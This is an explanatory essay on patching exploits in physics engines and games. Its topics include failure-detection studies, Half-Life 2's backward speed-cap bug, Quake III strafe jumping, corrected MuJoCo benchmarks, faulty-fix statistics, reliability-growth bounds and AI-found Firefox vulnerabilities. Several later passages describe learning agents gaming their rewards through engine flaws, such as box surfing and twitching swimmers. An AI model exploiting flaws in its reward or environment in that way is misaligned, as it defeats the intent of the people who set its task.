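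Checking for a condition that must never occur is a more durable test for an exploit than replaying a recording of it. In EA's climbing map, the test could check that no character gets above the elevator's platform without using the elevator. This test would still be valid if the designers changed the walls, but not if they added a second legitimate route.

### Watching for failures

Many developers have no access to the engine's code and judge a fix by looking at the screen. For *Runtime Failure Hunting for Physics Engine Based Software Systems* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues collected 500 video clips of games with physics failures, mostly from YouTube, and 500 without. Gravity violations, such as a police car hovering over a street, made up 40% of the failures. Another 28.2% broke Newton's laws of motion, 13.8% showed impossible bodies or postures, and 13.2% showed objects passing through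 each other. Somebody had noticed these failures and found them worth posting, so we can infer little from these proportions about subtle failures.

Li and colleagues then tried automatic detectors on the clips. The best was 69.2% accurate at deciding whether a clip contained a violation, where guessing would get 50%. It caught 62% of the faulty clips and wrongly flagged about 24% of the normal ones. Failures should be rare after a fix. If one clip in a hundred still contained one, that detector would raise about 38 false alarms for each real failure it caught. A differently prompted model scored up to 89.5% at naming the broken law, which is odd because a system has to notice a violation before it can name it. The best detector used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, so current models may do better.

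Some of the detectors did better on clips with several violations at once, and one improved from 67% to 76% accuracy. This is discouraging for testing a fix, because a patch that only weakens an exploit leaves smaller and briefer errors, which are harder to see.

Li and colleagues surveyed 32 developers, 84.4% of whom relied on visual inspection at least sometimes. The developers rated its effectiveness at 3.1 out of 5. Of the respondents, 87.5% said physics failures are hard to notice with the naked eye, and only 12.5% were satisfied with current detection methods. Most had no more than two years' experience and few knew physics engines well, so specialists might be more confident. But a specialist who watches a patched game for an hour could still miss an exploit that needs an unusual sequence of moves, just as a single rerun could, because the sequence may not come up.

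## What can a fix break?

A fix that stops an exploit can still break something else. The best-documented side effects come from commercial shooters, where human players rather than learning agents found the exploits. But an engine runs the same code for both, so a learning agent could also find and exploit flaws in a fix.

### A speed cap that makes players faster

Valve's shooter *Half-Life 2* runs on the company's Source engine, which descends from the engine of id Software's *Quake* (1996). Players of both games can move far faster than running speed by jumping again the moment they land, a technique called bunny hopping. *Bunnyhopping*, a page by the speedrunning community SourceRuns, whose members try to finish games as fast as possible, dates the technique to around 1997 or 1998 in *Quake*. *Half-Life 2* also gave the player a small push with every jump, and the pushes added up.

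Valve put a cap on this in October 2007, when it released *The Orange Box*, a bundle that included *Half-Life 2* and the new game *Portal*. It later published the code in a development kit, and a programmer who wanted to remove the cap quotes it in the forum thread *HL2 Bunnyhop restriction*. At each jump, the game does the following:

1. It calculates a bonus $A$, which is a share of the forward or backward speed the player's keys ask for. The share is a tenth for a sprinting or crouching player and a half otherwise.
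2. It calculates a cap $C$, which is the top speed for the player's stance plus the same share.
3. If the player's speed $v$ plus the bonus exceeds the cap, it subtracts the overshoot from the bonus.
4. If the player is holding the back key, it reverses the sign of the result.
5. It adds the result to the player's velocity along the direction the player is facing.

For a player over the cap, step 3 gives

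$$A - (A + v - C) = C - v$$

which is negative, so it acts as a brake. Someone who faces the way they are travelling ends up with a speed of $v + (C - v) = C$, as Valve intended. Someone who travels backwards without holding a key has a velocity of $-v$ along the direction they face, and the brake pushes them further the same way:

$$-v + (C - v) = -(2v - C)$$

Their new speed is $2v - C$, which exceeds the cap by $2(v - C)$, twice as much as before. If the player loses no speed between jumps, then after $n$ jumps

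$$v_n = C + 2^n (v_0 - C)$$

With a cap of 200, a speed of 210 becomes 220, then 240, then 280. Players call this accelerated back hopping.

The back key in step 4 shows what went wrong. The code uses the player's keys and view to guess which way the player is moving, and the guess can be wrong in two ways:

| Direction of travel | Back key | Speed after the jump |
|---|---|---|
| The way the player faces | Not held | $C$ |
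| The way the player faces | Held | $2v - C$ |
| Backwards | Held | $C$ |
| Backwards | Not held | $2v - C$ |

As with the cell count in Cheney's soft-robot simulator, the guess is usually right, but it relies on something the player controls.

SourceRuns' *Accelerated Hop* works through an example in the game's own units per second. A player sprints backwards, jumps at 352 and crouches in the air, which lowers the cap to 209. The next three jumps take them to 495, 781 and 1,353. (The page gives a slightly higher third figure because of an arithmetic slip.) A lower cap produces a bigger boost. Under the running cap of 285, the first of these jumps would take the same player only to 419. In the forum thread *Talking about the speed of ABH in HL2 4104(probably) and later*, a player reports that the game limits speed to 3,500, which this example would reach on the fifth of these jumps.

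The old exploit was much weaker because it produced steady growth, which the repair replaced with doubling. In the published code, the bonus for a running jump is 95, so without any cap a perfect series of jumps would add 95 each time.

Players found the exploit almost at once. According to SourceRuns, one noticed his speed "suddenly start increasing exponentially" on 10 October 2007, the day *The Orange Box* came out, but thought nothing of it until later that month. By 17 October another had posted a recording. The exploit is easy to find because jumping backwards is enough to feel the boost. A search that rewarded speed would probably find it quickly for the same reason.

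The Valve Developer Community's wiki page *Bunnyhop* attributes the flaw to an oversight. Braking against the player's actual velocity would have avoided it, because the resulting speed would then be $C$ whichever way the player faced. A developer could also have caught it without knowing the correct speed, by checking that a jump that triggers the cap never leaves the player faster than before. Testing this with the player facing a few different directions takes minutes. A tester who only repeated the old exploit, running forwards and jumping, would have seen the cap work correctly.

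### Strafe jumping in *Quake III*

Valve's fix went wrong because it relied on a bad guess. John Carmack, id Software's lead programmer, had a correct fix for a related exploit but didn't use it.

In strafe jumping, a player steers with the movement keys and the mouse while jumping repeatedly, and accelerates well past running speed. Lederle-Ensign and Wardrip-Fruin trace the cause through id's published code for *Quake III Arena* (1999) in *What is Strafe Jumping?*. When a player presses a movement key, the engine measures how fast they are already moving in the direction they want to go. If that is below the speed limit $s$, it adds a push. The catch is that it measures only the part of the velocity that points in the wanted direction. For a player moving at speed $v$, at an angle $\theta$ to that direction, this is $v\cos\theta$, and the engine keeps pushing as long as

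$$v\cos\theta < s$$

Suppose the limit is 300 and the player is already moving at 400, with the keys pointing 60 degrees away from the direction of travel. The engine measures 200 and concludes that the player has room to speed up. If it pushes by 3 units in that frame, the new speed is

$$\sqrt{400^2 + 2\cdot 400\cdot 3\cdot\cos 60^\circ + 3^2} \approx 401.5$$

Each frame adds a little speed, as long as the player keeps turning to hold the angle. Friction would normally remove the extra speed on landing, so the player has to jump again immediately.

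Carmack tried two remedies while *Quake III* was in development, and he described both in the public work notes now collected as the *John Carmack Archive*. In his entry for 3 June 1999, he listed a minimum delay of 250 milliseconds between landing and jumping again. It didn't touch the acceleration rule, but it gave friction time to work. It also stopped every other kind of quick second jump, and the entry's title mentions "lots of hate mail". Carmack still called strafe jumping an exploitable bug and wrote that practising it hard didn't justify its existence. But some reasonable messages had persuaded him that one immediate jump after landing might matter to the game, and on 27 June he listed a change that allowed a single quick jump without the delay. (Rock Paper Shotgun's *Old News* has him undoing the fix within a few hours, which doesn't match these dates.)

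The other remedy addressed the cause of strafe jumping. Carmack wrote that he had tried changing the code so that the technique "just didn't work", but thought this changed normal running "in an unfortunate way". Lederle-Ensign and Wardrip-Fruin found what is probably that attempt still in the published source code, disabled, with a comment that it is the "proper way" but "feels bad".

The switched-off version calculates the velocity the player requests and moves the current velocity straight towards it, never past it. The new velocity therefore lies on a line between the old and requested velocities, so the speed can't exceed the larger of the two, and no combination of keys can push a player from below the limit to above it. This is a good fix by the standard that separated the lasting repairs in the evolution experiments from the others, because it holds for movements nobody has tried.

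Carmack didn't say what felt wrong, but the two rules differ in ways a player would notice. When someone running forwards presses a sideways key, the old rule puts the whole push into sideways speed. The proper rule uses part of it to cancel forward motion, so sideways speed initially builds about 30% more slowly. The proper rule also slows players who are above the speed limit for a legitimate reason. A player thrown by a jump pad would lose speed by pressing forward, but not under the old rule. This function handles every player's movement, so a fix there can't affect only the people who abuse it.

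Carmack had seen this happen the year before, when a colleague rewrote the movement code in a *Quake II* patch to give players more control in the air. Players objected, and in July 1998 Carmack conceded in a note, which Lederle-Ensign and Wardrip-Fruin quote, that "subtle physics changes can have lots of unintended effects". The next day the change became an option that whoever ran a game server could turn on or off.

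### Old scores on a corrected simulator

Fixes cause a similar problem for researchers by changing scores. Many reinforcement learning papers report results on a set of tasks in which simulated robots run, hop or swim in MuJoCo. The set first appeared in 2016 in Gym, OpenAI's collection of training environments, and the Farama Foundation now maintains it in Gym's successor, Gymnasium. Hundreds if not thousands of papers have used the tasks, according to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, so any repair makes new results harder to compare with old ones.

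| Version | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0 | First release, in 2016 |
| 1 | Repaired several configuration errors |
| 2 | Moved to a newer version of the simulator, in 2018 |
| 3 | Let users adjust the reward and, slightly, the robots |
| 4 | Moved to the simulator's new official Python interface |
| 5 | Repaired rewards, friction and reported data; accepts other robot models |

Version 5 fixed some years-old errors. One robot's left foot had a friction of 1.9, while its right had 0.9. The tasks also give a bonus for staying "healthy", which mostly means keeping the body at a suitable height, but the program gave it at every step, even to a robot that had fallen. The Farama Foundation says that robots learn faster now that the bonus depends on being healthy.

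The third repair concerned a side effect of an earlier upgrade. In two Gym tasks, one with a four-legged robot and one with a humanoid, part of the reward is a penalty for hitting the ground too hard. In a bug report titled *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3*, users pointed out that under MuJoCo 2.0 the contact forces in both tasks read zero, so the penalty was zero too. Nothing crashed, but people who upgraded the simulator were now training on a different reward from those who hadn't, and their reward no longer discouraged hard landings.

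Correcting this caused some confusion. Version 4 changed how the tasks handled contact forces, which the maintainers justified by saying that including the forces in the robot's observations made learning worse. In a December 2022 comment reproduced by Lightrun, a maintainer conceded that this justification was wrong. They had overlooked that adding or removing the contact-force penalty changes the total score regardless of what the robot learns. Version 5 calculates the penalty correctly.

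Version 5 now penalizes hard landings, so a policy that behaves exactly as before can score lower. A new policy trained in version 5 may learn to land more softly, which would change both its behaviour and its score. A lower score in the new version doesn't mean that the learning method is worse.

*MuJoCo*, the Farama Foundation's guide to the Gymnasium tasks, explains which scores researchers can compare across task versions. Versions 2 and 3 give identical results with the same settings. Their results are also comparable with version 4's, except on the four-legged and humanoid tasks. Most tasks differ between versions 4 and 5, though Half Cheetah, a two-legged runner, behaves identically. Even when a task hasn't changed, results shift slightly between releases of the simulator because the order of its arithmetic operations affects rounding. Anyone who needs an exact repeat has to use the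 same MuJoCo release and the same seed.

The maintainers give each set of repairs a new version number and leave the old versions unchanged. Version 4 remains available so that people can reproduce published results, and versions 2 and 3 have moved to a separate package for the same purpose. The uneven feet and the bonus for fallen robots therefore still exist in the old versions, and a researcher who repeats an old experiment has to use them.

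### How often fixes go wrong

Nobody seems to have counted how many physics engine patches cause new problems, but researchers have counted faulty fixes in operating systems, which are also large, old programs that many people change. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011), Yin, Yuan and colleagues sampled fixes for bugs found after release in Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial system developed over 12 years. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the fixes were wrong and had affected users. For concurrency bugs, which appear only when parts of a program running at the same time interfere with one another, the share was 39%.

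Yin and colleagues also found that developers who had never worked on the files they were changing wrote 27% of the incorrect fixes. A game studio is in a similar position when it has to repair an engine it licensed, as the NERO team may have had to do with Torque.

Other estimates are lower. The software consultant Capers Jones, quoted in the blog post *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011), estimates that roughly 7% of repairs introduce a new defect, and more than 20% do in very complex and badly structured programs. Jones counts only new defects, but a fix can also fail by leaving part of the old problem in place. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes*, a study of Linux by Liu, Zhang and colleagues that was finished in 2022 and posted in 2025, counts a security fix as incomplete if it misses some of the original defects, repairs them badly or adds new ones.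 Valve's cap added a new defect, while Krčah's changed height measure left long bodies with another way to score.

Even a modest rate of faulty fixes matters over many rounds of patching. If each fix has a 14.8% chance of being faulty, independently of the others, the chance that ten fixes all turn out well is only 20%. That chance falls to 6% if the rate is 24.4%, and is only 48% even at Jones's rate of 7%.

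The fix for one regression can cause another, and the fix for that one may cause a third, as Xiao, Zheng and colleagues describe in *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*. At the rates above, such chains should usually be short. If every fix had a 24.4% chance of being faulty and every faulty fix needed exactly one more, each original bug would need about 1.3 fixes on average, and three faulty fixes in a row would happen about 1.5% of the time. These estimates are probably too optimistic, because a first fix often fails for reasons that also make the second one hard, such as tangled code or a developer who doesn't know it well.

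It is unclear how far these rates apply to games. The operating-system figures cover mistakes that were serious enough to reach users and that someone noticed. If a physics patch made one unusual movement slightly too fast, the error might go unnoticed for years, which would make the measured rate too low. But many game fixes are simpler than operating-system repairs. Closing a gap between two rocks, for example, is unlikely to break anything.

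### Why developers leave exploits in place

Given the risk that a fix will break something else, leaving a known exploit alone can be sensible, particularly if players like it. In an interview from the time of *Quake II*, hosted on the speedrunning site Speed Demos Archive, id Software's John Cash was asked about rocket jumping, in which players fire a rocket at their own feet and ride the blast. Cash said that id saw no reason to remove it, because it was "kind of a cool thing". In another studio's series, *Tribes*, players found that they could gain speed by gliding down slopes, and according to Rock Paper Shotgun, this was an official feature from the second game onwards.

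Strafe jumping also stayed in *Quake III*, and id's own level designers began to build for it, according to Lederle-Ensign and Wardrip-Fruin. On one well-known map, a difficult jump takes a player from a bridge to the most useful weapon in under 3 seconds, while walking takes 10 to 15. *Quake Live*, a later version of the game, included official lessons in the technique. By then, fixing the acceleration rule would have broken maps designed for strafe jumping and disrupted players' habits.

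Valve has treated the same kind of exploit differently from game to game. Momentum Mod's *Ahop*, a guide from a project that made accelerated hopping into a game mode, notes that the faulty cap in the published code applies only when there is a single player. The flaw either never reached Valve's team shooter *Team Fortress 2* or disappeared from it almost immediately. That makes sense, because a player moving at several times normal speed spoils the game only for other people. Most speedruns of *Half-Life 2* and *Portal* now depend on the technique, so a fix would prevent runners from matching existing records unless they kept an old copy of the game. *Garry's Mod*, a multiplayer game built on the same engine, was fixed nine years to the day after *The Orange Box* came out.

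Some developers make a fix optional. In 2010, Valve added a setting that lets people who run *Counter-Strike: Source* servers turn off the game's limit on bunny hopping, much as id had earlier let people opt out of the *Quake II* change.

In other cases the developers would like to fix the flaw but don't, because the fix would make the game worse. A smaller time step slows the game, and correcting the rule behind strafe jumping made running worse. The age of the code also makes it harder to fix. Lederle-Ensign and Wardrip-Fruin found the same acceleration function in *Quake II*, and nearly the same one in the first *Quake* and in games that other studios built on id's engine. Programmers at one of those studios signed their changes to id's code but not their changes to their own files. Lederle-Ensign and Wardrip-Fruin interpret this as caution about changing a system too complex to predict.

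An exploit is easiest to remove in a new game, because no maps, records or habits depend on it yet, but rewriting the code can introduce new flaws. Cash recalled that running diagonally to go faster had been a bug in *Doom*, id's previous series, and that the team wrote the movement correctly for *Quake*, so players could never do it there. But the bugs behind strafe jumping date from *Quake*.

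## Does the supply of exploits run out?

Each fix removes a flaw from an engine, but some fixes add a new one. Since the 1970s, software reliability researchers have studied whether repeatedly finding and fixing flaws ever removes them all from a program. Their main measure is the failure rate, which is how often flaws appear per hour of testing or play.

### A pool of equal flaws

Jelinski and Moranda published one of the oldest models in 1972. A program starts with $N$ flaws, each of which shows itself at the same rate $\phi$, and programmers repair each flaw perfectly as soon as it appears. By the time testers are waiting for the $i$-th flaw, $i-1$ are gone, so the total failure rate is

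$$\lambda_i = \phi\,(N - i + 1)$$

Every fix lowers the total failure rate by the same amount, $\phi$. Suppose an engine has 50 flaws and each causes a failure, on average, once per 1,000 hours. Testers first see a failure about every 20 hours, and after 25 fixes they see one about every 40 hours. The last flaw takes about 1,000 hours to find, longer than the first 25 together. It takes about 4,500 hours to find and fix all 50.

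*Parameter Estimation for a Specific Software Reliability Model* describes this model as extremely simple and states that conclusions from it have limited applicability. One difficulty is that developers can't observe $N$, the total number of exploits, so they have to estimate it from how quickly the gaps between finds lengthen. *Software models* reports that the standard estimate is occasionally infinite. This happens when the gaps aren't getting longer, because there is then no evidence that the supply is shrinking.

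Even when the gaps lengthen, the estimate can be very imprecise. In *NHL 26*, the yield declined over the 30 masked iterations. If each iteration counts as an equal amount of testing, the model's best estimate is 23 scoring strategies in total, four more than the search found. But by the usual 95% criterion, the data are compatible with anything from 19 strategies, which would mean none were left, to more than 300.

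### Flaws that differ in size

Players will encounter a missing wall in a busy corridor far more often than a gap that needs three precise jumps. *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1996) works out what testing achieves when each flaw shows up at its own rate. The British nuclear industry funded the work because it needed predictions that erred on the safe side.

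Take a flaw with rate $r$. If failures arrive at random, the chance that it stays hidden through $T$ hours of testing is $e^{-rT}$. If it does show itself, programmers fix it and it causes no more failures. Its expected contribution to the failure rate after $T$ hours is therefore

$$r\,e^{-rT}$$

This is small for a frequent flaw, which testers have almost certainly found, and also for a very rare one, which hardly ever causes trouble. The derivative with respect to $r$ is $(1 - rT)e^{-rT}$, so the contribution peaks at $r = 1/T$, where it equals $1/(eT)$. No flaw can contribute more than that, whatever its rate. For $N$ flaws, the expected remaining failure rate $\lambda_T$ therefore satisfies

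$$\lambda_T \le \frac{N}{eT}$$

With 50 flaws and 1,000 hours of testing, the limit is about 0.018 failures an hour, or one every 54 hours. After 10,000 hours, it falls to about 0.0018 failures an hour. A developer can calculate the limit from an estimate of the number of flaws, $N$, without knowing their individual rates.

The limit is usually too pessimistic, because a program reaches it only if every flaw has the rate $1/T$. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that if the rates range over five orders of magnitude, the true failure rate could be about four times lower. They also note that if a program had infinitely many flaws, each infinitely rare, testing and fixing would never lower its failure rate. The limit assumes that $N$ is finite, so it can't prove that the supply of exploits is finite.

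### Why the remaining flaws are the rare ones

The table covers 50 flaws, ten at each of five rates, and shows how many of them testers can expect to remain.

| How often each flaw shows itself | Flaws at the start | Left after 1,000 hours | Left after 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 hours | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Once in 100 hours | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Once in 1,000 hours | 10 | 3.7 | 0 |
| Once in 10,000 hours | 10 | 9.0 | 3.7 |
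| Once in 100,000 hours | 10 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| **All flaws** | 50 | 22.6 | 12.7 |
| **Failures per hour** | 1.11 | 0.0047 | 0.00046 |

In the first 1,000 hours, the failure rate falls by a factor of more than 200, but the number of flaws falls by only slightly more than half. Testers go from seeing a failure about once an hour to seeing one about every nine days of continuous play, and it usually takes unusual circumstances to trigger one. NERO's single round of patching was consistent both with fixes using up a limited stock of exploits and with each fix uncovering a subtler one, and in this example both happen.

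Exploits last longest when they are both rare and hard to notice. Some rare flaws are easy to recognise. In EA's climbing map, for example, anyone who saw the engine throw a wedged character into the sky would know something was wrong.

The spread in the table is realistic. Bishop and Bloomfield write in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction* that earlier research suggested failure rates follow a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the rates form a bell curve. They propose that the structure of programs naturally produces something close to it. One reason is that a flaw often needs several conditions to hold at once, and their probabilities multiply. A flaw that needs two one-in-ten conditions shows up in 1% of attempts, and one that needs six in one attempt in a million.

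The classic data come from Edward Adams's 1984 study of the faults that customers encountered in IBM's software products. About a third of these faults were so rare that each would occur only about once in 5,000 years of running on a single installation.

An exploit that happens about once in five thousand years of play isn't rare enough to ignore in a popular game. Five thousand years is about 44 million hours, and a million players at ten hours a week each would play that much in little more than four weeks. Once one of them posts a video, everybody else can repeat the exploit deliberately, however rarely it happens by chance.

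### How the bound holds up

Bishop and Bloomfield compared their bound with failure records. In one experiment, three programs written separately for the same task had 31 distinct flaws in total. Most intervals between failures were longer than the bound's minimum, as the bound predicts. One fell far below it because of a flaw that an earlier correction had introduced.

Records from telephone exchanges were messier. After long periods of use, reliability sometimes dropped again, apparently because engineers had installed exchanges at new sites where customers used them differently. Bishop and Bloomfield describe this as a saw-tooth pattern. When use moves into an untested part of the program, testing of that part starts from zero, no matter how long the rest has been tested. If use keeps returning to the same parts, the variation averages out and the bound holds again.

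### Fixes that refill the pool

Suppose each fix creates one new flaw with probability $q$. Fixing the original $N$ flaws creates $qN$ new ones on average, fixing those creates $q^2N$, and so on. The expected total number of fixes is

$$N + qN + q^2N + \dots = \frac{N}{1-q}$$

For 50 flaws, the expected number of fixes is about 54 at Jones's 7% rate of faulty repairs and 66 at 24.4%, the top of the operating-system range. At $q = 0.9$ it is 500. At $q = 1$, each fix adds as many flaws as it removes, so the process never ends. Ordinary rates of faulty fixes lengthen the work without making it endless, provided that $q$ stays the same. It could rise if the later flaws are in code that is harder to change.

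A new flaw also starts out untested. If a programmer introduces it at hour $T_c$, the limit on its failure rate at hour $T$ is $1/(e(T - T_c))$. Suppose testers have put 10,000 hours into the engine from the earlier example, and the latest patch is 100 hours old. A flaw in that patch could still cause up to 0.0037 failures an hour, twice the limit for the 50 original flaws combined. After another 10,000 hours this extra risk would have almost disappeared, which is why Bishop and Bloomfield expect faulty fixes to matter little in the long run.

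*Reliability growth models* describes a model by Littlewood and Verrall in which a repair can make the program less reliable, and the average gain per repair shrinks because testers tend to find the flaws most likely to show up first.

Games also gain flaws from new features. If developers add $a$ flaws per hour of testing, and each shows itself at rate $r$, then with $n$ flaws present testers remove about $rn$ an hour. The number settles where the two balance:

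$$rn = a \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{a}{r}$$

If development adds one flaw every 100 hours and each flaw is found at a rate of once per 1,000 hours, about ten flaws are present at any time. Testers keep finding one every 100 hours for as long as development continues. More flaws build up if each one appears less often. In this model, games that change several times a day, as NetEase's do, can't run out of flaws until the changes stop.

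### What the next flaw costs

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how quickly automatic searches run out of flaws they can find. They ran two widely used fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They then calculated what more machines would have found by speeding up the recorded runs, so that a flaw found after 16 minutes on one machine would take one minute on 16. This ignores the extra computing needed to coordinate the machines, so finding the flaws would take more computing than they calculated.

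Adding machines helped much more with finding the same flaws faster than with finding additional ones. On a benchmark of 25 programs, each with a known vulnerability, 512 machines found in under a minute what one machine had found in 5 hours 40 minutes. But each additional flaw found in the same time required multiplying the number of machines by a constant factor. If that factor is two, finding ten more flaws takes 1,024 times as many machines.

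The table of 50 flaws shows how this pattern can arise. It has ten flaws in every tenfold range of rates, so going from 1,000 to 10,000 hours of testing uncovers about ten, and finding the next ten would take 100,000 hours in total. Each doubling of testing uncovers about three. In a finite pool the pattern has to stop at the rarest flaw, but a developer can't tell from a steady yield per doubling how far away that is.

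Böhme and Falk give an example based on Google, which used more than 25,000 machines for fuzzing. In the example, the company finds nothing new for a month, then switches to 100 times as many machines and finds five critical flaws. After it fixes them, an attacker with 100 times as many machines again would find at most about five more. Game studios are in a weaker position than Google in this example, because players of a successful game put in far more hours than its testers did. If testers stopped at 10,000 hours, players who spent ten million hours behaving like testers would find practically all of the 12.7 flaws left in the table.

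The yield of new behaviour doesn't always fall smoothly. For three of the six programs that Böhme and Falk tested with one of the fuzzers, even exponentially more machines couldn't keep the yield steady. In another of their tests, the share of branches that the fuzzer reached in a program called libxml2 suddenly rose, so the researchers let it run for three months and found two separate phases of steady growth. A search that has slowed down may be about to reach a part of the program it hasn't seen.

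### Firefox and the search for the last flaw

The largest recent test of whether exploits run out comes from web browsers. They resemble engines under attack by a learning agent more than IBM's software does, because attackers deliberately look for rare flaws and need only one that works. Mozilla had tried for a few years to find flaws in its Firefox browser with AI language models, but the early attempts raised too many false alarms to be practical at scale. The method became practical in 2026, when an early round with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes. A newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, then found 271 vulnerabilities, which Mozilla fixed in a single release.

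Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concluded in April 2026 that software "defects are finite" and that developers will soon be able to find them all. It argues that programmers design software like Firefox in modules so that people can reason about it, which limits how complicated its flaws can be. The Firefox team had not seen AI models find any flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. A footnote adds that if AI writes more of the code and people stop understanding it, flaws could grow more complex as fast as the ability to find them, or faster.

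A second post, Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), reports that the team fixed 20 to 30 security flaws a month throughout 2025, then 60 to 70 in February and March, and 423 in April. Some of the flaws were 15 or 20 years old. Triggering one of them required a web table with more than 65,535 rows, and fuzzers had missed it for years. The post says that Mozilla hasn't "bottomed on all the latent bugs".

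New flaws kept turning up in Firefox over the following months. In its August advisory for Firefox 154, Mozilla (2026) listed new high-impact flaws, reported by outside researchers and an OpenAI employee. In the autumn, OpenAI said its GPT-6 Cyber model had found another 81 unknown flaws in Firefox, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Firefox 159 came with 167 security fixes at the end of October, according to TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026). TecStudio credits OpenAI's tools with all 167, which doesn't match OpenAI's figure of 81.

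Firefox 150, the April release, fixed at least 316 flaws, so 167 is roughly half as many. The drop could mean that fewer flaws remain, but it could equally mean that the team searched less or chose different parts of the code. Firefox also changes with every release, so some of the 167 may not have existed in April. To measure exhaustion, someone would have to repeat the same search on one unchanged version and see whether it stopped turning up new flaws. Mozilla has not published such a test.

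AISLE, a security company, agrees that the number of flaws is finite but thinks that the industry is "nowhere near the saturation point". AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* cites OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library in which a decade of continuous automated testing has kept finding flaws. The company's commercial interest in the answer is a reason for caution, but Böhme and Falk's results would also predict that discoveries continue slowly for a long time. Some theorists doubt the assumption that the number is finite. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) discusses how vulnerabilities could be dense in the mathematical sense, which would mean, roughly, that there is always another one between any two.

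Developers may run short of engineering time before they run out of exploits to fix. By November the Firefox team was spending 27% of its engineering effort on security fixes, up from about 10% a year earlier, according to the Taiwanese news report *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026). Google fixed a record 429 flaws in its Chrome browser in June. The head of Firefox, Ajit Varma, is fairly optimistic because the fixes arrive before attackers can use the flaws. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned that the surge in discovered flaws could cause more outages if companies handle it badly.

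The imperfect-fix formula supports Nadella's concern. If 7% of April's 423 fixes introduced a new defect, they would add about 30 defects, as many as the security flaws Firefox used to fix in a month. Most of the new defects would probably have nothing to do with security, but somebody would still have to find them.

Mozilla's most encouraging result came from a fix for a whole class of flaws. Researchers had repeatedly escaped Firefox's sandbox, which confines each website's code, by tampering with shared JavaScript templates that the browser's privileged part also uses. Mozilla froze the templates by default instead of repairing each escape route separately. The team found many attempts to use this method in the logs of its AI searches, and the change had stopped them all. The reordered update that ends the spring's energy gain works in the same way. In terms of the bound, such a fix lowers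 $N$ by many at once, whereas more testing only raises $T$.

### What changes when the tester learns

Bishop and Bloomfield assume that each flaw's rate stays constant, that removing one flaw doesn't affect the rates of the others, and that programmers correct every flaw the first time it appears. Learning agents violate all three assumptions.

Agents don't find exploits at a constant rate. An agent might go hundreds of millions of episodes without surfing on a box and then do it routinely. How soon that happens depends on how much reward the intermediate steps earn. Suppose an exploit takes five correct moves in a row, and random play gets each right one time in ten. A random tester completes it once in 100,000 attempts on average. A learning agent can pick up the moves one at a time, after about ten tries each, if every correct move earns a little reward. If only the finished exploit earns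 reward, the agent does no better than random play until its first success.

A flaw that would take a human player centuries to trigger can be among the first that an agent finds. Sims's twitching swimmers exploited a flaw of this kind, which was easy to find because each slightly faster twitch gave slightly more speed. Other flaws are easy for people to find but hard for agents, because the steps towards them earn no reward. Testing with agents leaves the flaws that earn no reward or have no rewarded steps leading to them, and these aren't necessarily the ones that human players trigger least often.

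Fixes also change the rates of other flaws. In *NHL 26*, Fuchs and colleagues used masking to find strategies whose rates had been close to zero only because another strategy earned more reward. A tester who applied the theory after the 20 ordinary runs would have concluded that any weakness other than the snapshot and the backhand must be very rare.

In hide-and-seek, patching one exploit may have made another possible. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) places the patch for endless running before the waves of new strategies that ended in box surfing. If that order is right, the patch helped bring about box surfing, because hiders who can escape over the horizon don't need a fort, and seekers have no reason to ride a box unless there are fort walls to get over.

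Hours of testing before a patch are therefore of little use in calculating the bound afterwards. The telephone exchanges had the same problem at new sites. In theory, the bound applies again once such variations in use average out, but an agent's behaviour shifts with every fix that removes its best strategy. A cautious developer would therefore restart $T$ at each such patch. With 50 flaws and only 100 hours since the last such patch, the limit is 0.18 failures an hour instead of 0.018.

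Even that is too generous if the agent has settled on one strategy. An agent that repeats the same shot for 90 of those 100 hours has spent only ten testing the rest of the goalie. Bishop and Bloomfield faced a similar problem in their experiment with three programs, where the testers restarted the whole test sequence after every correction. They didn't count the repeated tests as testing time, because a program that had already passed those tests was not going to fail them.

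The third assumption fails because someone has to recognise an exploit before anyone can fix it. Bishop and Bloomfield consider the case where a flaw has to show itself $d$ times before programmers identify it, and the limit becomes

$$\lambda_T \le \frac{Nd}{eT}$$

If reviewers recognise an exploit only once in 20 occurrences, $d$ is about 20. The limit for 50 flaws after 1,000 hours then rises from 0.018 to 0.37 failures an hour. For a simulated swimmer that gets 2% of its speed from an integration error, $d$ could be effectively infinite, and the flaw would then remain however long the search ran.

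A studio can get closer to the theory's assumptions by rewarding its agents for novelty. EA's exploring agents are rewarded this way, so closing a gap in a wall doesn't change what they look for, and the hours they have already spent elsewhere on the map still count as testing. They are poor at finding exploits that take skill, such as a well-timed shot at a goalie, so a studio still needs agents that try to win to find those.

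## Does a stronger search reopen an engine that seemed clean?

How often a learning agent finds a flaw depends on the agent as well as the flaw. If a search finds nothing, the engine may be clean, or the search may have been too short, too small or of the wrong kind. An Atari game is a clear example because nobody changed it between searches, so different results can only come from differences in the searches.

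### A bug in Q\*bert

In Q\*bert, a 1980s arcade game, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, changing the colour of each cube they land on. The level ends when all the cubes have changed. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) tested an evolution strategy, a simple kind of evolutionary search from the 1970s, on the Atari console version and seven other games.

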